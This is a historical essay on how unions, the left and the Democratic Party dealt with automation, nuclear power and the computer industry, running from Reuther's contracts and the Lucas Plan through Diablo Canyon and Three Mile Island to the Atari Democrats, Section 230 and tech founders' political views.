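In a 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik, Antonio Ciccone adds that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. This makes a reform more likely to last, but it could enlarge the majority with no interest in compensating the losers.

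Unions can avoid some of this difficulty because they bargain over contracts and can strike if an employer breaks one. The dock fund was more credible than a politician's promise because the union helped run it and its members still controlled the work. Laid-off miners had no such power over the coal fund.

### Reuther, the Triple Revolution and the automation commission

Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, wanted all workers to share in rising productivity, whether or not their union could block a particular machine. From 1948, his contracts with General Motors included a yearly raise based on the growth of output per hour, an idea the company had proposed. If output and pay per hour both rise by 3 per cent, the labour cost of a car stays the same. But a factory that needed 100 workers to make 100 cars now needs only 97, unless it can sell 103 cars. Reuther argued that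 companies would find enough buyers only if wages rose across the economy.

Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, liked to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford engine plant. A manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the company would sell them cars. In 1955 he won payments from Ford that topped up laid-off workers' unemployment benefit. In 1958 he proposed that the car makers divide half of their profits above a 10 per cent return equally between workers and customers, but they refused. His approach did more to protect the pay of workers who kept their jobs than to prevent job losses.

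In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists, told President Lyndon Johnson that the system of earning a living through jobs was breaking down. Its members included the socialist writer Michael Harrington, the chemist Linus Pauling and the car worker James Boggs. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves.

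The committee argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Since most people could buy those goods only with wages, the economy would have idle factories and unemployed workers at the same time. The committee pointed out that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5 per cent or higher. It estimated that eight million people wanted work, twice the official figure, and put unemployment among Black teenagers at about 30 per cent.

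"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, called for public planners to encourage automation and for government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, an idea that resembles today's proposals for AI dividends. For the transition, it proposed public works, new housing, 100,000 more teachers a year and government licences to regulate the pace of change. It also asked unions to organise the unemployed and bargain for people who had lost their jobs to machines. The programme was ambitious and pro-technology, but its backers included only a few union officials and no major union. A White House aide replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject.

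Congress created the commission that August. According to the New York Review of Books, its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The 14 members included Reuther, two other union presidents, the economist Robert Solow and several business leaders. Thomas Watson of IBM joined in 1965 but took no responsibility for recommendations about computers, because his company sold them.

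*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the "extreme view" that jobs would soon become obsolete. Productivity growth had accelerated, but there had been no sudden break. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the previous 35 years, but outside farming the rate had risen only to 2.5 per cent.

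The commissioners attributed unemployment to slow growth in spending. If output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent, with no change in hours, total output has to grow by about 4.5 per cent to keep unemployment from rising. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960. Growth then sped up, helped by tax cuts from 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent at the end of 1960 to 4.1 per cent at the end of 1965.

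That fall in unemployment is strong evidence against the committee's forecast. The committee had also warned that military spending was holding unemployment down, and the Vietnam War was now increasing that spending. But a permanent collapse in the need for workers would have been hard to mask with military spending, and employment kept growing for the rest of the decade.

The commission chaired by Howard Bowen wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." The distinction was little comfort in the coalfields, where employment had fallen by 46 per cent in the seven years to 1954. Bowen called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope.

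The commissioners recommended some of the same remedies as the committee, including a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Reuther and four colleagues complained that the report lacked urgency and said the remaining obstacles were "essentially political". They were right about the politics, because Congress never adopted a general income guarantee.

### Wilson's white heat

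Britain's Labour Party tried to build a national programme around automation. In October 1963 its leader, Harold Wilson, told the party conference that a scientific revolution was coming and that only socialist planning could turn it to everyone's benefit. He warned that if private owners controlled automation, a few people would profit and many would lose their jobs. He said the Britain forged in the "white heat" of this revolution would have no room for restrictive practices or outdated methods among workers or managers.

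The speech offered more influence to scientists, planning to the left, and a government of experts to voters who disliked Britain's old class system. Wilson won the 1964 election and created a Ministry of Technology. Its first minister was Frank Cousins, the leader of Britain's largest union, so organised workers seemed to have a central place in the project.

Cousins resigned in July 1966 over the government's plan to restrain wages. Ministers were asking unions to give up pay rises at once for growth that might come later, which was hard for a union leader to defend. His successor, Tony Benn, ran a growing ministry that supported the computer industry and encouraged companies to modernise. David Edgerton argues in *The "White Heat" Revisited* (1996) that the ministry came to doubt that a shortage of research was Britain's main problem.

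A separate state agency promoted mergers to create larger and more efficient companies. With its support, the electrical firm GEC took over its rival AEI in 1967. The next year GEC closed AEI's works at Woolwich, which employed more than 5,000 people. A 1965 law entitled many dismissed workers to a lump sum based on age and length of service. This legal right was harder to withdraw than a minister's promise, but it gave workers no say in the decision to close a factory.

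### The Lucas Plan

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, tried to gain that say. The company had cut its workforce from about 18,000 in 1970 to about 13,000 by the middle of the decade. Shop stewards, the representatives workers elect in each workplace, had formed a joint committee across 17 sites and 13 unions. In 1974 they met Benn, who was by then the industry minister, and he suggested that they draw up their own plan for the company.

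The stewards wrote to about 180 outside experts for ideas, but only a few replied. They then sent their members a questionnaire asking what skills and equipment each site had and what people could make with them. In January 1976 they published a plan with about 150 products, including home kidney machines, heat pumps, a hybrid engine for cars and a vehicle that could run on roads and railways. The plan also proposed remote-controlled tools for dangerous work, which would follow a skilled worker's movements instead of replacing the worker.

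According to Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott's *The Lucas Plan* (1982), managers at Lucas Aerospace said the company would stay with its existing business, about half of which was military. They also refused to negotiate with the joint committee, because this would have given workers a voice in what the company made as well as in pay and conditions.

The government did not force them to. Wilson had moved Benn to another department in 1975, and Benn's successors treated the plan as a matter for the company and its unions. National union officials were uneasy because the committee crossed the boundaries between their unions and dealt directly with ministers. The federation that officially represented engineering workers did not recognise the committee. Each group could therefore refer the stewards to another.

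Lucas might not have been able to sell heat pumps or hybrid cars at a profit in 1976, even though both became large industries decades later and admirers of the plan often cite them. Still, the company rejected the plan without seriously trying most of the products. The plan put few workers' jobs at risk, but it would have required managers to give up power, and the stewards had no ally willing to force them to.

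### Did employers design machines to weaken workers?

Mike Cooley, an engineer who helped write the Lucas Plan, believed that engineers could design technology to use people's skills instead of removing them. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, had argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers usually preferred the opposite because managers try to move the planning of work from the shop floor to an office and leave workers with simple tasks.

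Employers divide skilled jobs partly because it lowers labour costs. A job might need two hours of skilled work and six hours of unskilled work, when skilled workers earn $6 an hour and unskilled workers $3. A craftsman who does all of it costs $48, while dividing it between a skilled and an unskilled worker costs $30. Dividing the job also makes the craftsman easier to replace and weakens his position in a strike.

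David Noble tested this kind of argument on automatic machine tools, first in a 1979 essay and then in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate a lathe or milling machine. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, programmers worked out the movements in an office and put them on punched tape. Companies largely abandoned record-playback, and Noble argued that an important reason was that managers wanted to take control away from machinists.

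Noble's evidence includes managers who openly hoped for that result. But the US Air Force, which paid for much of the early work on numerical control, also had a technical reason to prefer it. New aircraft needed parts with complicated curves that even a good machinist would struggle to cut by hand, so there might be no perfect first part to record. This makes it hard to tell how much managers' desire for control mattered.

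Numerical control did not always have the effect managers wanted. Machinists still had to correct faulty programs and deal with worn tools. In *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983), Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories and found that German firms more often let machine operators do the programming. The same type of machine could therefore support quite different divisions of work.

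Later evidence on jobs is mixed. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), by Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith, studies computer-controlled machine tools in the United States from the 1970s. Total employment rose in the industries most exposed to these tools, but less-educated workers lost jobs and college graduates gained them. This counts against the idea that the machines simply destroyed work, though it fits Braverman's fear that many production workers would lose out.

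William Lazonick showed in a 1979 study that British manufacturers had hoped the self-acting mule, Marx's main example of a weapon against strikes, would free them from relying on skilled adult spinners. In Lancashire, however, the men who ran the new mules kept charge of their assistants and built some of the strongest unions in the country.

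## Nuclear power: from support to opposition

In the 1950s Walter Reuther welcomed nuclear power, as he did automation, provided that private companies did not keep all the gains. Many liberals and union leaders agreed with him. By 1980 the main environmental groups opposed new reactors, several large unions had doubts, and the Democratic Party proposed in its platform to retire existing plants as other energy sources became available. The building trades unions still wanted reactors, but they had lost most of their allies on the left.

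### Public reactors and the Fermi lawsuit

President Dwight Eisenhower launched his "Atoms for Peace" policy in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. A 1946 law had given the federal Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on reactors. Eisenhower wanted private companies to own them, but Democrats who supported public power protested that he was giving away technology taxpayers had paid for. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes more than six months of bitter debate, including one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, before Eisenhower won passage of a law allowing private ownership in August 1954.

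Two years later Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California, both Democrats, proposed that the commission itself build six large reactors in different regions. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suspected them of wanting an "atomic TVA". The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, was demanding faster work on atomic power, but *Changing Nature* (Southern, 2014) notes that the United Mine Workers helped to defeat the bill because reactors would compete with coal. The bill passed the Senate and failed in the House by twelve votes. According to Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*, 27 Democrats voted with the Republicans, so seven of them could have reversed the result by switching sides. In that year's campaign, Democrats attacked Eisenhower for building reactors too slowly and said little about their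 dangers.

Reactor manufacturers also wanted protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let companies profit from a reactor while its neighbours carried most of the risk of a catastrophe. It capped liability for any one accident at about $560 million, of which private insurers covered roughly $60 million and the federal government covered the rest. A study for the commission that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so victims might have recovered 8 cents in the dollar.

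Reuther's union, the UAW, was already in a legal fight over that kind of risk. In August 1956 the commission let a private consortium start building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it used. The commission's own safety advisers had doubted that anyone knew enough to run it safely there. The UAW and two other unions challenged the permit. *The Most Dangerous Man in Detroit*, a tribute to Reuther by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, puts the UAW's membership around Detroit and Toledo at about 500,000.

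Time's *Power Play* portrayed the hearings as another dispute between supporters of public and private power. Southern thinks the unions were sincere about the danger and calls their case the first known grassroots protest against nuclear power. The unions could easily have had both motives, since a union that distrusted private utilities would hardly trust one with an untried reactor near its members' homes. An appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored the permit in June 1961. By then three men had died in an accident at a small military reactor in Idaho. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Reuther pointed out that Fermi 1 was three hundred times larger. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though the accident injured nobody.

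### The Sierra Club and Diablo Canyon

Conservationists in the 1950s had their own reason to like reactors, which could generate power without flooding a valley. David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, recommended building them instead of a dam at Echo Park in the Rocky Mountains. But reactors need cooling water, and by the mid-1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wanted to build a series of them along the California coast.

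One of PG&E's sites was Nipomo Dunes, which the Sierra Club hoped to turn into a park. The club's president, William Siri, a biophysicist who considered nuclear power safe, negotiated a deal in which PG&E would give up the dunes if the club accepted a plant at nearby Diablo Canyon. The board heard that the canyon was a "treeless slot". But according to Schrepfer's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (1992), neither Siri nor the local leader who presented the deal with him had been inside it. Martin Litton, a director who missed the meeting, then showed his colleagues photographs of the canyon's oaks and undeveloped shore. The club reversed its position over the next thirteen years.

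| Date | Who voted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 1966 | Board | Accept the Diablo Canyon site, 9 to 1 |
| April 1967 | Members | Uphold the board, 11,341 to 5,225 |
| December 1968 | New board majority | Oppose the plant |
| April 1969 | Members | Reject the board's new position, about 3 to 1 |
| Early 1974 | Board | Oppose new reactors until safety and other problems are solved |
| May 1979 | Board | Oppose a licence for Diablo Canyon |

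The early votes are a poor measure of members' views on nuclear power. Frederick Eissler, who cast the only vote against the deal in 1966, thought reactors were dangerous. Brower joined him and argued that more electricity would bring more industry and more people. But Siri's side asked members to support the elected board and honor the club's agreement with PG&E, and Schrepfer thinks this appeal probably decided the 1967 referendum. The board was also angry with Brower over money and his habit of acting without permission. He lost the 1969 board election, resigned that May and founded Friends of the Earth. In 1971, the new group sponsored a meeting that called for a halt to nuclear power and the closure of every reactor.

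The Sierra Club twice declined to oppose nuclear power in 1972. Federal hearings then revealed that the commission had based its assurances about emergency cooling on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. In November 1973 the *Los Angeles Times* reported an earthquake fault about two and a half miles from Diablo Canyon, where the first reactor was three-quarters finished. A few months later the club's board voted to oppose new reactors. Its resolution also repeated Brower's old objection to "unnecessary economic growth", but the timing suggests that the safety evidence persuaded directors he had failed to convince. Members later backed the new policy by 69 to 27 per cent.

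### How Calvert Cliffs gave opponents a means of delay

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, gave opponents of individual nuclear plants a new way to challenge them. The law requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects, and the alternatives to it, before approving it. An agency can still approve a harmful project, but opponents can sue if it skips a required step.

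The Atomic Energy Commission tried to do as little environmental review as it could. Its licensing boards could ignore effects other than radiation, such as hot water killing fish, unless somebody raised them. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay. The court told the commission that it could not "sit back, like an umpire" and had to examine environmental effects itself at every stage (*Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n*, 1971). Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) recognised at once that the ruling would apply to every other federal agency too.

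The commission stopped licensing plants for about eighteen months while it rewrote its rules. If a utility has borrowed $500 million at 10 per cent for an unfinished plant, one year of delay adds $50 million in interest and two years add $105 million. A small group that could never win a statewide vote could therefore impose large costs by delaying a plant in court, which is one reason abundance writers now want to limit environmental review.

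But the ruling did not stop Calvert Cliffs, which began producing power in 1975. It also did not immediately deter utilities, which ordered about 20 reactors in 1971 and about 40 in 1973.

### Marcuse, Schumacher and Lovins

Several writers supplied a general view of technology, which the lawsuits over fish and cooling pipes had not required. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse questioned Marx's confidence that machinery would serve workers once they owned it. He argued that modern science treats nature as material to predict and control, and that companies and governments come to treat people the same way. They also provide enough comfort that most people stop wanting anything different. Nationalising a factory would therefore not free its workers if it kept the same machines and the same goals.

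Marcuse thought full automation could free people from drudgery, and he drew on the same passage of the *Grundrisse* that inspired later optimists. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in 1968 that Marcuse never explained what a different kind of science would look like, since any society has to control nature to feed itself. Marcuse's readers could more easily use his work to criticise a reactor than to design an alternative.

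E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) compared technologies by the cost of equipping one worker, which he put at £1 for a traditional craft in a poor country and £1,000 for a modern factory. He recommended technology that cost about £100 per worker, so that £1 million would equip 10,000 people instead of 1,000. Total output would still be lower if each factory worker produced more than ten times as much as a worker with the cheaper equipment, but Schumacher cared more about giving people useful work. He also thought no amount of prosperity could justify accumulating radioactive waste that nobody knew how to make safe. He was not a neutral judge of nuclear power, because he had spent twenty years as an economist at Britain's state coal board and nuclear power was coal's main rival.

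Opponents still had to explain where the country would get its energy. Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked for Friends of the Earth, gave them an answer in a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He contrasted a "hard path" of large power stations with a "soft path" of efficiency and small renewable sources, and he objected especially to heating homes with electricity. A power station turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so an electric heater delivers about one unit of heat for every three units of fuel burned. A good gas furnace would deliver more than two from the same amount of fuel. Insulation and sunlight could replace much of that heating without using fuel.

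The calculation is less damaging to nuclear power today. An electric heat pump can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and uranium, unlike gas or oil, can't be burned in a home furnace. Lovins was more accurate about energy demand. He thought the United States could hold its energy use in 2000 to about 95 quadrillion British thermal units, far below most official forecasts, and it used about 99. But renewable sources supplied only about 6 per cent of that, much less than he had hoped, and fossil fuels supplied most of the rest.

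### Do reactors require an authoritarian state?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner, a political theorist who grew up near Diablo Canyon, asked whether a technology could favour one kind of government whoever owned it. He distinguished the strong claim that some technologies require a particular form of authority from the weaker claim that they merely suit it. His clearest example of the strong claim was the atomic bomb, which has to be kept under a strict chain of command. He thought nuclear power might become another example if utilities began to reuse plutonium from spent fuel. Thieves could make a bomb with the plutonium, so governments would be tempted to spy on workers and protesters.

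The strong claim is convincing when applied to how a nuclear plant is run. A reactor needs trained operators who follow procedures, guards, and an inspector who can shut it down. Residents could not take turns operating it, even if their town owned it.

The argument is much less convincing when applied to a whole country. Soviet ministries, American companies and a public power district in Nebraska have all run reactors. Voters in democracies have also rejected them. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a plant they had already built, and Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out their reactors eventually.

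France offers some support for the weaker claim. Its government began a large reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament, and it moves plutonium under armed guard. But France already had a powerful central state, which may explain both the reactors and how the government chose them. The United States never tested Winner's worst case, because President Jimmy Carter halted plans for commercial plutonium recycling in 1977. Nuclear waste is still a problem for anyone who dismisses Winner, because someone has to manage it for longer than any government has lasted.

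### Three Mile Island and the building trades

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a commercial nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. More than 100,000 people left the area. Official investigators estimated that people nearby had received very little radiation, but the accident had happened at a plant that its owners and regulators had called safe.

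Public opinion of nuclear power moved less than the technology's later reputation suggests. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that supporters once outnumbered opponents by three to one, and still did by two to one in October 1978. Their lead narrowed after the Three Mile Island accident but did not disappear. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42 per cent of people said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it made no difference. By November 1981, however, 56 per cent opposed building new reactors. Five years earlier, 48 per cent had wanted more plants and 31 per cent had not. These polls used different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

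Activists reacted more strongly. The Sierra Club turned against Diablo Canyon that May, and about 40,000 people rallied against the plant in June. Police arrested 1,900 people during a two-week blockade there in 1981.

The building trades did not join them, because a large plant could employ several thousand construction workers for years. In 1976 these unions had campaigned against Proposition 15, a California ballot measure backed by the Sierra Club that could have closed existing plants. Voters rejected it by about two to one. In 1978 the building trades agreed with large contractors not to strike on nuclear sites. Other unions had less to gain from nuclear construction. Miners, car workers and machinists were among those who met in Pittsburgh in October 1980 to promote safe energy and full employment. The miners' interest had hardly changed since 1956, but they now had environmentalists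 as allies.

### Why nuclear power lost the left

Utilities and the left turned away from nuclear power for partly different reasons. Utilities ordered only four reactors in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled all four. Siri had told the Sierra Club that electricity use doubled every decade and that "nothing short of world-wide disaster" could change the trend. But in the ten years after 1973, electricity use grew by only about a quarter. A utility that sold 100 units in 1973 and built enough plants to sell 200 would have found buyers for about 125.

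Costs were rising at the same time. PG&E first applied to build a single reactor at Diablo Canyon, with a capacity of a million kilowatts, for $188.4 million. It eventually built two, with a combined capacity of 2.2 million kilowatts, for $5.6 billion. That is about thirteen times as much per kilowatt, or four times after inflation. Opponents caused some of the delay, but PG&E also had to strengthen the plant against earthquakes. In 1981 it discovered that engineers had used the wrong blueprints and installed some safety equipment backwards. Across the industry, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Stricter regulation may have added to those expenses, so legal procedure still deserves some of the blame, but it cannot have been the whole problem.

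High costs gave critics an argument against reactors, but many had turned against them before the worst overruns. Cold War Daily's *Why does the left cede technological progress to the libertarians?* dates the left's disillusionment with technology to about 1973 and lists Vietnam and the oil shock among its causes. Some anti-nuclear activists had first organized against the war. Mothers for Peace's *Our History* records that the group formed in 1969 to oppose it and began its legal campaign against Diablo Canyon four years later. Brower also came to see reactors and bombs as one problem, especially after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor.

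But people could oppose nuclear weapons and still support nuclear power. Reuther became an officer of SANE, a group founded in 1957 to oppose nuclear testing, while still calling for public nuclear power. The Vietnam War probably did more to turn people against nuclear power, because it led them to distrust official experts. The Atomic Energy Commission had earned some of that distrust, since it both promoted reactors and judged their safety until Congress broke it up in 1974.

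New values probably influenced how people interpreted the evidence. Siri accepted that a reactor would melt down somewhere one day, and compared it to a dam bursting. Brower concluded that nobody should take the same risk to meet a demand he considered excessive. Better engineering could reduce their disagreement but not settle it.

The French case suggests that ownership also mattered. The Communist Party and the largest union federation, the CGT, supported nuclear power through the 1970s, although another federation, the CFDT, was critical. A state company built and ran the reactors, and the CGT was strong among its staff, who had secure jobs and generous benefits. American unions had also wanted public reactors in 1956, but lost by twelve votes. Public reactors might not have kept American liberals in favor of nuclear power, because France had another reason to support it, which was that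 it had little oil or gas. Still, the French case shows that the left did not have to abandon the technology.

### Democrats return to nuclear power

Climate change has given environmentalists a new reason to value nuclear power, which produces almost no carbon dioxide. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 59 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, up from 43 per cent five years earlier, and support among Democrats rose by 15 points. Supporters most often said nuclear power was clean, and opponents most often mentioned safety. Men and women were further apart than the parties, with 74 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women in favour.

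Democrats' answers about nuclear power depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) asked about federal encouragement, while Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) asked about national priorities and about a plant nearby.

| Poll | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Favour more plants | 69% | 52% |
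| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Want federal encouragement | 54% | 38% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Favour a plant in their own area | 59% | 40% |

Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it. Other pollsters report much higher support. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) cites one survey in which 72 per cent favoured nuclear energy. Few people have strong views, however. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, concludes that most Americans think about nuclear power only when a pollster asks, and that their answers mostly reflect party and cultural loyalties. Because opinions are weak, politicians have some freedom to change position, at least until they choose a site.

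In 2016 the utility PG&E agreed with Friends of the Earth, the electricians' union and others to close California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant by 2025. The deal included about $350 million to retain and retrain the plant's workers. In 2022 the state's Democratic-led legislature, worried about power shortages, passed a law to keep the plant open until 2030.

New York has gone further. It closed the Indian Point plant near New York City in 2021, and gas replaced much of the lost power. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, now wants to add five gigawatts of nuclear capacity to the state's existing 3.4. World Nuclear News' *New York unveils advanced nuclear master plan* (2026) reports that she completed a 30-point plan for it in November. She presents nuclear power as a reliable, emission-free way to keep costs down. Canary Media's *New York’s big new bet on nuclear energy* notes that she had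 also weakened the state's climate law that year as New York struggled to build large renewable projects.

The New York Power Authority, a public body, is to develop at least one of the five gigawatts. The idea resembles Gore and Holifield's, though the authority plans to work with a private developer and has approved ten candidates, according to World Nuclear News' *New York names contenders for next step of nuclear programme* (2026). A publicly controlled project could still run over budget. The last new American plant, a pair of privately led reactors in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The authority also needs a community willing to host its reactor, and judging by Gallup's national figures, Republican towns upstate may be more receptive than the Democratic voters who elected Hochul.

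## The Democratic Party and the computer industry, 1980 to 2026

Around 1980, as Democrats were turning against nuclear power, several of the party's younger politicians began promoting computers. Journalists called them Atari Democrats, after the video game company. They included Senators Gary Hart, Bill Bradley and Paul Tsongas, Representative Al Gore and Governor Michael Dukakis. Tsongas found the label glib but thought it reflected a real concern with keeping up with Japan (Tedium, 2023). The alliance they began with the computer industry lasted into the 2010s, and most of the industry's employees still support Democrats.

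### The Atari Democrats and the unions

They first proposed an industrial policy. According to Wraight's *Rethinking the American Industrial Policy Debate*, they wanted a federal agency or bank, modelled on Japan's trade ministry, to pick "sunrise" industries and support them with subsidies, tax credits and cheap loans. Declining industries would get help too, but only for a short time and under an agreed plan to modernise.

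Many union members worked in the declining industries. The AFL-CIO also wanted an industrial policy, but one that would rebuild steel and car making. Critics on the party's left called the Atari Democrats' version a "corporate agenda" that would speed the movement of companies from the Midwest to the South and the West Coast, where unions were mostly weaker. In the 1984 presidential primaries the AFL-CIO backed Walter Mondale over Hart, who had voted against the loan guarantees that saved the car maker Chrysler.

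Atari itself gave the unions an argument in February 1983, when it announced that it would move production of home computers and games to Hong Kong and Taiwan and lay off 1,700 American workers, a quarter of its US workforce. Most of its production workers were Hispanic or Asian, and one of those laid off had earned $5.35 an hour. *Atari Moves to Asia* (Shorrock, 1983) reports that the glaziers' union had been organising the plant and accused Atari of moving to escape it. Unions had not yet organised any plant in the area's electronics industry. One analyst thought the move could cut the cost of Atari's most expensive computer by 25 per cent, while the union's organiser put the saving at 3 or 4 per cent after transport. Atari's profits had also just collapsed, so it may have moved partly in panic.

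Forecasts at the time gave laid-off factory workers little hope. Manufacturing had lost two million jobs in three years, and the forecasting firm Data Resources expected high technology to create fewer than a million in ten. Two Stanford researchers predicted that by 1990 the country would add 600,000 jobs for janitors and maintenance staff but 200,000 for computer systems analysts.

Some liberal economists also opposed industrial policy. Charles Schultze, who had advised President Jimmy Carter, could not imagine an American official telling steel towns which of them would survive. He expected supporters of declining and rising industries to trade votes until both got subsidies. Other critics said that venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, already did what industrial policy was meant to do. Mondale had once thought industrial policy would "do it for the Democrats", but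 he dropped the idea before he won the nomination and lost to Ronald Reagan.

The government helped the computer industry in ways that required less public spending. In *The Politics of the American Knowledge Economy*, Short (2022) finds that both parties readily supported stronger patent rights between 1980 and 1994, while public spending on research and higher education did not keep up with what voters wanted. Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency for only two of those years. From 1981 the government also challenged far fewer large mergers, and later Democratic presidents continued that approach.

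### Clinton's settlement

Bill Clinton had supported industrial policy as governor of Arkansas, and as president he appointed two of its best-known advocates, Robert Reich and Laura D'Andrea Tyson. His administration put more money into research and set up centres to help small manufacturers adopt new methods. But it relied on private investors much more than the Atari Democrats had originally proposed. In 1997 Clinton signed a cut in the top tax rate on long-term capital gains from 28 to 20 per cent.

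In December 1995 Clinton vetoed a bill to make it harder for shareholders to sue companies whose share price had fallen. Technology executives were furious, and Congress overrode him. The next summer, having learned how much the industry cared about these lawsuits, he opposed Proposition 211, a California ballot measure that would have made them easier to bring, and dozens of executives endorsed his re-election.

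The Telecommunications Act of February 1996, whose main purpose was to open telephone and cable markets to competition, gave the industry something more valuable by deciding who was responsible for what people wrote online. In 1991 a federal court had ruled that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a libel in a newsletter it carried but did not review. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be liable, because it screened messages and so behaved like a publisher. A company that screened out offensive messages therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that screened nothing.

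Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to remove that risk. Under the amendment, now called Section 230, a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove material in good faith without becoming liable. It does not cover copyright or federal crimes.

This immunity from lawsuits cost the government nothing, but it left some injured people with no one to sue. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received death threats. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that he could not sue America Online, even though he had asked it to take the posts down. He could have sued the person who wrote them, but he never found out who it was.

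Clinton's labour policy also favoured the industry. A 1996 law that raised the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour also exempted many computer professionals who earned at least $27.63 an hour from overtime pay. Over the AFL-CIO's objections, he later signed laws that temporarily raised the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers from 65,000 to 195,000.

### The Obama years

The alliance was closest under Barack Obama. In 2012 his antitrust officials let Facebook buy Instagram, and the next January they closed an investigation of Google's search business without suing. In January 2012 Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have made websites liable for hosting pirated material. Film studios and the AFL-CIO, which represents many film workers, supported the bill. That month Google, Wikipedia and other sites asked their visitors to complain to Congress,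 and support for the bill collapsed within days.

Donations also moved towards the Democrats, though less than the party's reputation in Silicon Valley might suggest. *Political contributions by American inventors* (Short 2024) matched patents with campaign records for 30,603 inventors. In 1980, 68.5 per cent of those who donated gave to Republicans. By 2014, 62.9 per cent gave to Democrats, although Republicans still received 58.5 per cent of the money. The sample includes inventors in farming and oil, who lean Republican.

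Democrats' technology policies may not have caused inventors' shift toward the party. Short compared inventors with donors of the same sex who worked for the same employer and lived in the same congressional district. The inventors were no more likely than these colleagues to give to Democrats, and after 2008 they were slightly less likely. Inventors had become more Democratic mainly because the places where they lived had. By 2012 more than half of their donations to Democrats came from 1 per cent of the country's postal districts, so the party gained a lot of money in areas it was already winning.

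### What founders wanted from government

The best evidence on the industry's own opinions is Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 (16 per cent) replied. They left out 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States.

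Three quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had supported Donald Trump. They were very liberal on social questions, with 96 per cent in favour of same-sex marriage. Eighty-three per cent also favoured higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82 per cent wanted universal health care even if it raised taxes. But 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers. Seventy-four per cent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

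The researchers asked people which of four positions came closest to their own view on whether government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Position | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Democratic voters | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 53.8% | 2.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% | 20.9% |
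| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 74.7% |

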